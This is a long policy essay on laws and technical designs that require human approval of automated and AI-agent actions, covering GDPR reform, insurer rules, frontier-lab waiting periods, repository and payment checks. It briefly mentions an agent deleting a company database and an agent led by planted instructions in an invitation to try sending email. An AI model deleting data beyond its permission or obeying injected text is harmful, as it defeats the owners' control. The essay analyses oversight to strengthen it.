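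Under the new arrangement, staff correct twice as many mistakes per hour, because they find eight in 100 cases rather than 40 in 1,000. But 32 more people go without a loan they should have had. The later review would correct as many mistakes as the earlier one only if at least half of the wrongly refused applicants complained, and many people who receive an automated refusal will assume it is right or not know that they can object.

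Review on request also works only if someone can still undo the decision. A lender can grant a loan a week late, usually without much harm, but there is no comparable remedy after an agent has published a secret or wiped a database. The British approach therefore suits decisions about people better than irreversible actions by agents.

The reform improves on the old law in one respect. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a firm should gain nothing by adding an employee who accepts whatever appears on the screen. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Firms also have less reason to add a token approver now, because they can easily comply without one.

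The EU may move partly in the same direction. The Commission's November 2025 package would rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a rejected loan applicant can argue that the lender didn't need to automate because its staff could have read the file. The package would remove that argument but keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

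The change is not yet law, so Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still stand. Member states agreed their position on this part of the package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they were heading into negotiations with Parliament. Many members of Parliament had opposed changes to the GDPR when the Commission first proposed them.

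### A mandate that California added

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Arizona, Maryland and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

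The law is sensibly designed for a rule that must survive commercial pressure. Software may still approve care on its own, so most patients see no delay, and the insurer pays for a physician's time only when it wants to refuse care. The law also applies equally to competing insurers, although state insurance law generally doesn't apply to large employers that pay for their workers' care themselves.

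The requirement is weak because an insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, so it has no financial incentive to have physicians read carefully and overrule the software. In 2023, before SB 1120, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process applied to claims for treatment patients had already received, so it did not deny anyone care.

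A doctor's signature on a refusal looks the same whether the review took one second or five minutes. At about 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of a doctor's time. Five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, the longer reviews would raise the total cost from $15,000 to $3.75 million.

SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the individual patient's history, which makes a 1.2-second review hard to defend. It also lets the state inspect the AI tools. There is little public evidence on whether insurers comply. Their systems presumably record when a reviewer opens a file and when they sign the refusal. Publishing the typical interval would be a simple first test, since nobody can read a medical history in a second or two, although a long interval wouldn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention.

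### A waiting period for every frontier lab

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a delay on a much larger scale. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It is meant to prevent a cycle in which each generation of models speeds up the next until nobody can follow what is happening.

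A waiting period ends whether or not anyone has consented, so it is not quite a human-approval requirement. But it gives people time to examine a model before its effects spread, and Amodei would pair it with a government power to block training or release. The waiting period would also interrupt a lab only once per major model. For the same amount of human attention, a few pauses a year disrupt a lab's work much less than stopping an agent every 30 seconds.

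Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, reads the gap between this and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

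A company might stop at two weeks because a longer wait could erase its lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone waits 14 days, it still starts using its new model 46 days before the rival has an equivalent. If it alone waits 75 days, it starts 15 days behind. If a law makes both wait 75 days, the lead stays at 60. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which leaves room for only a short voluntary wait. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

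Amodei also thinks competition can push companies toward responsible practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. Safeguards that require little sacrifice could plausibly spread this way. Anthropic has also accepted more demanding ones, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as a way to allow time for security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety-related work. Rivals did not have to match any of these measures, and a day earlier Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for its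 latest model's progress.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs while the many firms that build small custom models cannot. The arithmetic is sound, since an audit that costs $5 million is negligible for a company with billions in revenue but could put a startup out of business.

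How far Sacks's charge applies depends on whom the law covers. A law that covers only firms training frontier models wouldn't affect a firm that adapts an existing model for its customers. But legislators may find it hard to keep the law that narrow, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. If legislators extended the audits to those models, Sacks would have a much better case.

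The charge is weaker against the waiting period, which delays a company but leaves it free to sell its model in the meantime. The leader still benefits, though. Karpf (2026), a critic from the opposite side who wants more regulation, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In the example above, a universal wait preserves the leader's 60 days, while a voluntary wait puts them at risk. But almost any equal burden tends to preserve the existing order, and a rule that benefits its sponsor can still protect everyone else.

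*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime. Amodei wants both. He argues, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that complying with a new safety law should not shield a company from being sued, and that liability alone won't ensure safety. Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, agrees on both points. They are probably right for the risks that motivate the proposal, since a company can't pay for a loss larger than everything it owns.

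None of this is law yet. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Why outright repeal is rare

Of the laws discussed here that were in force, only the UK's version of Article 22 has been repealed, though people there kept a right to human review. Governments have found it easier to change when a requirement takes effect, what it covers or the stage at which a person is involved. Each of these changes has a respectable justification and attracts less opposition than a vote to remove people from decisions altogether.

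The timing of the AI Act's postponement is probably not a coincidence either. An approval requirement may be most vulnerable after it passes and before it is enforced, because every firm then saves money if it is delayed. Once the rule applies, firms that have hired overseers and redesigned their products have less to gain from repeal, and may not welcome rivals who never had those costs. People who have used the rule, as the Uber drivers did, will also defend it.

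These few prominent laws are not a fair sample, and they show little about how often legislators drop such rules before a vote. They are still evidence against the simplest version of the competitive argument, in which a costly human step has to disappear from the law. European law has kept a rule against purely automated decisions for three decades, in Article 22 and its predecessor, while computers took over most of the work of assessing loans. Nobody measured what the people involved did during that time, so their role remains in doubt. Payment authentication and crew rules are a better test because their human step is easier to observe.

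## Building approval into software, credentials and hardware

A technical check for approval blocks an unapproved action immediately, whereas a legal mandate punishes a firm for skipping approval, usually long afterwards. But someone always controls the place where the check runs and can remove the check. The five places where a check could run differ mostly in who controls them.

| Where the check runs | Who can switch it off | Main cost besides the approver's time | Does it bind someone running a downloaded model? |
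|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The user | Very little | No |
| An administrator's settings | The employer | Lost work when the settings can't load | Only on the employer's machines, in programs that read the settings |
| The company hosting the model | That company, and often its customer | Customers who leave for a less strict host | No |
| The resource acted on | Whoever runs the resource | A separate check for every resource | Yes |
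| The chips | The chip maker or a licensing authority | Years of development and new hardware | In principle, but only for amounts of computation |

### Checks close to the agent

The software around a model turns its output into actions and can pause before any of them, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a strict version of this pause. Before each action, a program checks the proposed action against a record of the agent's identity and limits and against the firm's rules, then returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate" with a signed log entry. Only "allow" lets the action run, so an escalated action has to wait. The program uses no AI model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. If the identity record has expired or the rules are unavailable, the answer is "deny".

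A check like this adds almost no burden until it escalates, but it protects only the program that includes it. Claude Code users can use a setting to start sessions with prompts off, and someone who runs a downloaded model chooses all the surrounding software, so they can leave the check out.

An employer can prevent its staff from turning approval off. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, administrators can do this for Codex users and can also require a prompt before particular commands, such as those that publish code. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes similar controls over Claude Code for an organisation's owners. The rules hold best on devices that the employer manages, where the operating system can prevent users from editing them.

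Strict enforcement also requires the program to refuse to start until it has the current rules. Anthropic offers this as an option for Claude Code, but warns that with it on, nobody can start the program when Anthropic's server is unreachable. If 100 developers who cost €60 an hour lose an hour's work, the firm loses €6,000. Many firms will accept weaker enforcement to avoid such losses, and OpenAI describes the delivery of its cloud-managed rules as "best-effort".

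The larger limitation is that these settings enforce whatever management wants. The OpenAI file that can require a human approver can also require automatic review, which prevents employees from choosing to approve actions by hand. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own configuration, which turns on automatic review for routine work and requires approval before an agent contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. Administrator settings therefore stop impatient employees from turning off human approval, but they don't stop a firm from doing so if it decides approvers cost too much.

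The user has less control over the company hosting the model, since the model can't produce its next step unless the host runs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers mark functions that the agent must pause before using. AWS then sends the function's name and details to the customer's application, which is supposed to show them to a person. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* makes clear that the customer has to build that part, so the host can be sure that the agent paused, but not that a person answered.

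A host could require more and suspend customers who don't comply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies already use suspension widely for other purposes. But a suspended customer can move to a host in a country with looser rules, and a host has no control over computers on the customer's own premises.

### A change that needs a second person's signature

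The resource itself is a better place for the check. Suppose a firm keeps the code for its booking website in a GitHub repository. The website runs whatever is on the repository's main branch, the official version of the code. The firm uses the settings described in GitHub's *About protected branches* to require signed changes and approval from someone other than whoever last edited the proposal. It also applies these rules to its administrators, whom GitHub exempts by default.

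The firm also wants the approval itself signed. A digital signature is a code that a person computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. GitHub ties an approval to the approver's account, so in this example the firm adds a required check that looks for the signature too. A change then goes through these steps:

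1. Anna, a developer, asks a coding agent to fix the booking form. The agent works on a separate branch, where it takes 100 actions without waiting for anyone, and submits the result through Anna's account.
2. GitHub blocks the merge into the main branch, because the change has no approval from a second person. Anna can't provide it, since the change came from her account.
3. Ben, a colleague, reads a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. He approves the change in GitHub and signs the identifier of that exact version with his own key.
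4. If the agent now alters even one line, the identifier changes and Ben's signature no longer matches. GitHub also cancels his approval, and Ben has to look again.
5. Once both the approval and the signature are valid, GitHub merges the change. The firm's deployment system, which alone holds the credentials for the live website, installs it.

If Ben takes ten minutes at €60 an hour, the firm pays €10. Approving all 100 actions one by one, as in the earlier example, would have taken 50 minutes and cost €50. Here, the agent can start another job while Ben reads. But his signature doesn't prove that he read carefully, and Dissanayake's participants left most silent defects in finished code unfixed.

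An agent with its own account needs a slightly different rule, because Anna would count as a second party and could approve work she had ordered. GitHub prevents this for Copilot, its own agent, by not counting the approval of the person who asked for the change. For other agents, the firm can require two human approvals.

### Why the model's maker doesn't have to cooperate

None of the five steps depends on which model wrote the code. GitHub checks the account, the approval and the content of the change, and it would block an unapproved change whether it came from a commercial agent, a downloaded model or Anna herself. Even an agent that is badly trained or acting on false instructions cannot change the website directly, because it lacks the credentials.

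*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point with an agent that reads an invitation containing planted instructions and then tries to use an email tool. The system denies the request because the user hadn't authorised the destination and the details came from an untrusted source. It doesn't have to recognise the planted text as malicious. The user then sees the denial and can confirm it, allow the action once or narrow the agent's permissions. This is easier than answering an open-ended "allow this action?" because the user already knows which rule the request broke.

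The same design works for other resources if the agent never holds the credentials. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a separate custodian holds them. The user approves a precise description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation. A firm could protect the key it uses to sign software releases this way, and a bank can refuse to move money without the account holder's consent.

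But each check protects only its own resource. The repository rule would not have protected PocketOS's database, which its agent deleted without changing any code. Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent's work needs separate authorisation at each boundary, because permission to read a document, for example, doesn't include permission to send it. A firm that wants approval for code changes, deletions and payments has to set it up three times, perhaps with three suppliers.

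A check at the resource also lacks context. GitHub can show Ben what would change but not why the agent wanted to change it. A check in the agent's own software has access to the full task history but is easy to switch off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that no single placement provides both a view of the workflow and control of the boundary. A sensible firm would therefore use both, with the agent's software supplying the history and the resource enforcing the decision.

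### When the gatekeeper relaxes the rule

Whoever runs the resource can still weaken the requirement, and GitHub now lets its customers do so. Before March 2026, a person had to click a button before GitHub would run automated jobs, such as tests, on code from its Copilot agent. This helped protect secrets that the jobs may have access to, but it also slowed the work. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced that administrators could turn off the requirement.

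The second change, available since September, lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a pull request needs, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). In the example, Copilot could then give the approval that GitHub had required from Ben, and only the firm's separate signature check would still require a person.

Both options are off by default, and administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain files. Letting an AI approve corrections to the help pages while a person approves changes to the payment code seems reasonable. But GitHub sells the agent that human approval slows down, and defaults can change quickly, as Claude Code's did.

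The firm's customers, however, could demand proof of human review. SLSA, a set of security levels for software, offers a format for that proof. The highest level of its Source track requires two trusted persons to agree to every change, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. An organisation may exempt particular bots, such as one that moves code between repositories. The repository issues tamper-resistant records of which rules it enforced. If the firm switches a rule off temporarily, it can claim continuous enforcement only from the time the rule is switched back on.

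This partly solves the "lemons market" problem that Catalini and colleagues describe. A buyer can now verify that two people agreed to a change, but not that either of them read it. Without buyers who check, a rival that lets Copilot approve everything saves €10 on each change.

A code repository is a weak way to enforce human approval, because the firm using it chooses the host and the settings. A requirement enforced by whoever provides a resource binds firms much more tightly when they can't switch to a laxer provider, as when the law makes every bank ask for consent.

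Some environments have no gatekeeper who can require human approval. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, distinguish systems that one organisation governs, platforms that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments, where agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs. Management can require approval within a firm, and a marketplace can make it a condition of membership. On the open internet, each bank or repository can guard what it holds, but nobody can require approval for everything else. For instance, an agent may not need anyone's permission to publish false claims on its owner's website.

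### Limiting permissions by risk

An approval check at the resource can still send people far too many requests. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include AI companies and government safety institutes, states that approving each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. It finds that this kind of approval is "already showing strain" according to the industry's own evidence. Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval.

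The Consensus still supports human approval at defined points, based on how risky and how reversible an action is. It would also relax the requirement for agents that have proved reliable. That may be the right policy, but it means even many supporters of human oversight expect the number of approvals to fall.

AWS recommends letting agents read data without approval, requiring one reviewer for minor changes, and setting stricter requirements, possibly including a second reviewer, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should sort the requests, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead an AI model doing the sorting. If no reviewer responds in time, the request should go to someone else or the system should fall back to a safe option, usually blocking the action.

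Reviewers may also give standing permission for routine operations, as many Claude Code users do. AWS recommends limiting each permission to one command, one resource or one pattern of details, and the firm should be able to inspect and revoke it. High-risk operations should get no standing permission, or should need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS advises against ever permitting all future operations of one type, since that removes human oversight of them.

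Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 actions only read data, eight make routine changes and two delete something. Under these tiers the agent requests approval ten times instead of 100, or only twice if a reviewer has already approved the routine pattern. At 30 seconds each, approvals take five minutes instead of 50, or one minute with the routine pattern approved. The firm keeps most of the protection if the rules sort actions correctly, but writing good rules takes skilled work for every new tool.

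AWS publishes all this as guidance, so customers can still approve everything in advance. If AWS made the guidance mandatory, customers who dislike waiting for approval would probably move to its competitors.

### What chips could verify

Every AI model needs chips, which makes hardware a possible place to enforce approval. Ansari reviews 20 proposed controls on chips and computing power. The ones that work today mostly let an authority see who is using large amounts of computation. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Inspectors can also visit buildings.

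More ambitious designs would put the control in the chip itself. In one, thousands of small security circuits count down an allowance of computation and stop the chip when the allowance runs out, unless an authority has renewed the chip's licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would need only about 0.5 percent as many transistors as the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

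Time is the larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A project that started in April 2026, when Ansari's review appeared, would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes slowing chips down by degrees, also describes most enforcement mechanisms as policy proposals that nobody can build yet.

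Some checks don't need new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could read the code on existing chips to confirm that they aren't running a large training job. But the operator would have to show its secrets to the inspectors, which companies and governments may refuse to do.

A few proposals do involve approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes devices that need an authority's consent to perform "some or any actions", but for a chip, an action is a piece of computing work such as a training run. Other researchers have suggested requiring several governments to sign before a large run can start. Ansari considers that idea speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens when a signatory fails to respond. If it worked, it would suit infrequent checks such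 as Amodei's waiting period.

Approving an agent's individual actions is a different problem, because an action's effect can't be judged by how much computation it takes. A command that lists the contents of a database takes as much computation as an equally long one that deletes them. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs roughly 10 trillion operations to write a 50-token command, which is a trillionth of the training computation at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

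One design adds a separate processor that monitors all data entering and leaving the AI chip. In principle, it could hold back a command to delete a database until someone approved it. But the command takes effect on another computer, so the processor would have to determine that a piece of text was a command, which account it would use and whether the database was live or a test copy. The database's host already has much of this information and can block the deletion with ordinary software.

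Chip controls could still support an approval requirement indirectly. An authority that licensed data centres could withdraw the licence of one that ignored the rules, which would be a heavier penalty than most fines. But someone would first have to discover the violation by other means.

### Why rules for model makers are not enough

A legislature might instead require the companies that make AI models to build approval into them. This would work reasonably well for models that run only on their makers' servers, but much less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models and that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Open-weight models were in wide commercial use by 2026, so firms that dislike an approval rule can realistically use them instead.

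If the rule applies only to hosted models, it would even encourage firms to switch to downloaded ones. In the earlier worked example, a firm could avoid losing €29 per job by running a downloaded model that is a few months older, which may be just as good for routine work.

Rules for model makers would still affect many people, since most users lack the hardware or patience to run a large model themselves. Many who choose an open-weight model rent it from a cloud company, and a law could cover those companies too. But the firms most determined to avoid approval are the most likely to buy their own machines.

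Requiring approval at the resource doesn't create this incentive. The firm with the downloaded model still has to get its change into the repository and its payment through the bank, and it waits as long for consent as a firm that uses a commercial agent. If legislators want a person to approve payments or changes to medical records, they should put the duty on banks and hospitals. Supervision would cost more because there are far more banks and hospitals than leading AI companies, but most of them already answer to a regulator.

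## European payment authentication, an approval step required of all competitors

European banks already have a duty of this kind. When a customer pays online, the bank usually must not release the money until the customer confirms the payment, for example with a fingerprint in the bank's app. The legal term is strong customer authentication (SCA). Article 97 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the EU's main law on payments, requires every payment provider to apply SCA when a customer starts an electronic payment.

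Strong customer authentication (SCA) makes a payment wait for a person's consent, and it binds competing firms that would each rather not annoy their customers. Legislators did not write it with AI in mind, though, and the approver is a customer, not an employee. The rule operates on a very large scale. People with cards from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) made about 111 billion card payments in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

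### How a customer approves a payment

The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). Suppose Maria buys a pair of shoes online for €80:

1. The shop sends the payment request to Maria's bank through the card network.
2. The bank shows Maria the amount and the name of the shop.
3. Maria proves who she is with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows (a PIN), something she has (her phone) or something she is (her fingerprint). These must be independent, so a thief who learns the PIN still lacks the phone.
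4. Her confirmation produces a code that works once, for €80 and for that shop only. If anyone changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid.
5. The bank checks the code and releases the money. Without a valid code it refuses, and after at most five failed attempts in a row it blocks further ones, at least for a while.

Linking the approval to the amount and payee serves the same purpose as Ben's signature in the repository example, and again it doesn't matter what software sent the request.

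Skipping the step is also expensive. The European Parliament and Council decided that a customer who has not acted fraudulently bears no loss if their bank did not require SCA. If the shop or the shop's bank fails to accept SCA, it must compensate the customer's bank. In the break-even condition, the combined s of the firms that skipped the step rises to 100 percent.

In practice, customers still bore 38 percent of card fraud losses in 2024. The share ranged from 12 percent in some countries to more than 87 percent in others, possibly because banks in some countries are quicker to find customers grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) makes such findings harder to rely on. A customer of a Polish bank had typed her login details into a fake copy of its website and lost about €700. The Court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund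 an unauthorised payment at once unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud. If the bank thinks the customer was grossly negligent, it must pay first and prove the negligence afterwards.

### How much fraud SCA prevents

In 2024, card payments to recipients outside the EEA had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic payments. The EBA (2025) points out that the law does not require SCA for those payments and that firms often don't use it. The gap may overstate the effect of SCA, because the two groups of payments may also differ in other ways that affect fraud.

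Much of the gap seems to come from payments crossing a border. The EBA and ECB's figures imply that card payments to another EEA country, where SCA applies, had roughly five times the domestic fraud rate. Banks may cooperate less well across borders. Foreign card payments are also probably more often online, where the fraud rate was 13 times that of in-person card payments. Even payments that went through SCA had much more fraud when the recipient was outside the EEA.

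Criminals with stolen card numbers also seek out shops that don't ask for confirmation, so SCA may push some fraud abroad instead of preventing it. The gap between the two regions would then be larger than the amount of fraud SCA stops.

Within the EEA, card payments without SCA had only twice the fraud rate of those with it. This comparison is closer, but it errs in the opposite direction, understating SCA's effect, because banks tend to exempt payments that look safe. Credit transfers (payments sent directly from one bank account to another) even had more fraud with SCA than without it, because many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems.

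SCA probably reduces card fraud a good deal. If payments to other EEA countries are the right baseline for payments outside the area, the factor of 17 falls to between three and four, and the comparison within the EEA gives a factor of two. Both are more believable estimates of SCA's effect than 17. A comparison with the years before SCA would be better, but full data begin only in 2022, after it took effect.

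### When the customer approves the theft

Fraud across all types of payment came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17 percent more than the year before, though it stayed at about 0.002 percent of the money people and firms moved. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of the fraud. Criminals tricked customers into starting the payment in 74 percent of credit transfer fraud by value, up from 65 percent in 2023.

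In a typical case, a caller claims to be from the bank's security team and persuades the customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer opens the real app, sees the amount and the payee, and confirms with their fingerprint. The money goes to the criminal even though every step of SCA worked. The rule that makes a bank pay for skipping SCA doesn't help the victim, because the bank did require authentication. Customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from credit transfer fraud. The EBA and ECB suspect that some banks treat every payment with SCA as one that the customer authorised.

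SCA is therefore good at establishing that the account holder consented, but much worse at showing that they understood what they approved. Anthropic's paid testers had nothing at stake when they approved dangerous commands, but the average fraudulent credit transfer was for €2,155, often of the approver's own money, so having a lot to lose evidently doesn't protect people from a convincing story. These figures don't give a catch rate, because nobody counts the people who became suspicious at the confirmation screen and stopped.

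The same weakness would matter if an AI agent were itself deceived. The agent could present a payment to a criminal as an ordinary invoice, and the customer would have little reason to refuse.

### What the step costs, and its late start

Data on the approval step's drawbacks is much harder to find than data on its benefits. The EBA and ECB count frauds and losses but not the purchases that customers abandon at the confirmation screen.

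By a rough calculation, even a low rate of abandoned purchases would outweigh the savings from SCA. Online card payments that skipped SCA because the bank judged them low-risk lost about €0.08 per €100 to fraud in late 2024. If SCA halved that, it would save €0.04 on a €100 purchase. A shop that earns €10 on the sale would lose more than this if over one customer in 250 gave up. Some of those customers would buy elsewhere, so the loss to society is smaller, but shops still have a clear reason to want exemptions.

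Firms' efforts to avoid SCA are indirect evidence that it costs them something. The compromise text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) describes "abusive reliance" on categories of payment that fall outside SCA, and mentions the practice of processing payments through a company outside the EU to escape the requirement.

The launch was also difficult. Financial Institutions News reported that SCA was due to apply from September 14, 2019. That week, in *Depuis ce 15 septembre, l’Europe impose l’authentification forte des paiements électroniques*, Wery (2019) expected that millions of Europeans would have to get used to an extra step when paying online. But many shops and banks were not ready, so the EBA let national regulators delay enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020.

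Legislators have postponed the AI Act's oversight duties, much as regulators delayed enforcement of SCA in 2019. SCA shows that a postponement doesn't have to lead to repeal. However, SCA already applied when regulators delayed enforcing it, whereas the AI Act's legislators moved the start date itself and permanently exempted some existing systems.

### Exemptions

Banks may skip SCA in several situations:

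- **Small amounts.** In a shop, a contactless payment of up to €50 can go through without it. Online the limit is €30. The bank has to ask again after a certain total (€150 in shops, €100 online) or after five payments, depending on which counter it uses.
- **Trusted payees.** A customer can put a payee on a list, which itself requires SCA, and then pay that payee without further confirmation.
- **Repeated payments.** Only the first in a series of identical payments to the same payee needs SCA.
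- **Low measured risk.** The bank's software scores each online payment, looking for unusual spending, a strange location or signs of malware. If it finds nothing and the bank's overall fraud rate is low enough, the payment can go through.

The low-risk exemption is the most interesting for AI agents because a bank must keep its fraud rate low to use it. For card payments, the exemption covers amounts up to €100 if the bank's fraud rate is at most 0.13 percent, up to €250 at 0.06 percent, and up to €500 at 0.01 percent. If the rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, the bank must stop using the exemption in that range until the rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. Auditors check the figures every year.

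A similar rule could let a firm's agents act without approval as long as the harm they caused stayed below a threshold. But some harm, such as a subtle error in a medical record, is harder to count than fraud. Banks can calculate a fraud rate because customers notice missing money and complain.

In 2024, 40 percent of card payments by number went through SCA, but these made up 64 percent of the value. Since the average card payment was €36, payments with SCA averaged about €58 and those without it about €22. The exemptions therefore move customers' attention toward larger sums. They also save time, since confirming the other 67 billion payments at ten seconds each would have taken about 185 million hours.

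Whether the exemptions have hollowed out the rule depends on how much fraud gets through them. For online card payments in the second half of 2024, the EBA and ECB's figures were:

| Why the payment skipped SCA | Fraud per €10,000 spent |
|---|---|
| Trusted payee | €2 |
| Low measured risk | €8 |
| Small amount | €11 |
| Started by the merchant | €12 |
| Repeated payment | €13 |
| Other reasons | €16 |

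The figure for all online card payments in 2024, with and without SCA, was about €9. The low-risk exemption looks sound by this standard, since the payments that banks exempted had a slightly lower fraud rate than average. Fraud was close to zero for contactless payments, which make up most of the exempt payments in shops.

The worrying rows are "started by the merchant" and "other reasons". Firms report most of these payments as outside the scope of SCA rather than exempt from it, so no fraud threshold limits them. These payments made up 48 percent of the online card payments without SCA, and the EBA and ECB want to investigate whether firms are classifying them correctly. The conditional exemptions seem to have made SCA tolerable without giving up much protection. The more serious weakness is that firms can classify payments as outside the rule.

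### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to renew the requirement, with few changes to SCA itself. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that member states approved the new regulation by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. A committee of the European Parliament backed it on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14. According to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026), the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

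The Council's text states that the requirements for SCA should not change substantially, but it adds clear definitions of the categories that firms have abused. For example, an order counts as a telephone order only if the customer places it by non-digital means. A merchant can start a payment under a standing mandate without SCA, but the customer must go through SCA when setting up the mandate.

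The larger changes concern customers who are tricked into approving a fraudulent payment. If a consumer approves a payment because a criminal impersonated their bank, the bank will have to refund the full amount within 15 business days, unless it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Someone who pays a criminal posing as a relative or a police officer gets no refund under this provision. Banks that fail to monitor payments for signs of fraud will have to cover the resulting losses. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* adds that banks must refuse a payment when the payee's name doesn't match the account.

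Customers will also be able to set spending limits that the bank can't change on its own. If a customer raises a limit through an app or by phone, the increase takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. A criminal on the phone then has to keep the victim deceived for four hours, during which the victim might talk to someone else. Like Railway's 48-hour undo window, the delay protects people who make a bad decision at first by giving them time to reverse it.

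With these measures, legislators still require the customer's approval but rely on it less. They have added automated checks and made banks pay in some cases where the approval fails.

### AI agents that buy things

AI agents already shop for people. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) says that 10 million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that purchases averaged over $200. In Europe, that average would be far above the €30 exemption limit for small online payments, so many of these purchases would need the customer's confirmation.

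For most shopping, that adds little work, because the agent can compare a hundred shops on its own and the customer confirms only the payment. SCA also stops an agent from paying by itself, unless it controls both factors. An agent could supply both if it knew its user's password and could read the codes sent to their phone, but it couldn't supply a fingerprint.

Confirmation at the moment of payment is a bigger problem when the customer is asleep or the purchase has to happen within seconds. The usual solution is a signed mandate, with which a person consents once, in advance, to a set of limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, works roughly like this:

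1. Maria asks her agent to buy two tickets to a concert when sales open, for at most €150. The agent writes this up as an "intent mandate", which can also set a deadline and name the permitted sellers.
2. Maria reads the mandate and signs it digitally with a key on her phone.
3. When sales open, the agent finds two tickets for €140. It produces a "cart mandate" that records the exact items and price, together with proof that Maria's conditions allow them.
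4. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and the bank that an agent made the purchase while Maria was absent. They can accept the payment, refuse it or ask Maria to confirm it after all.

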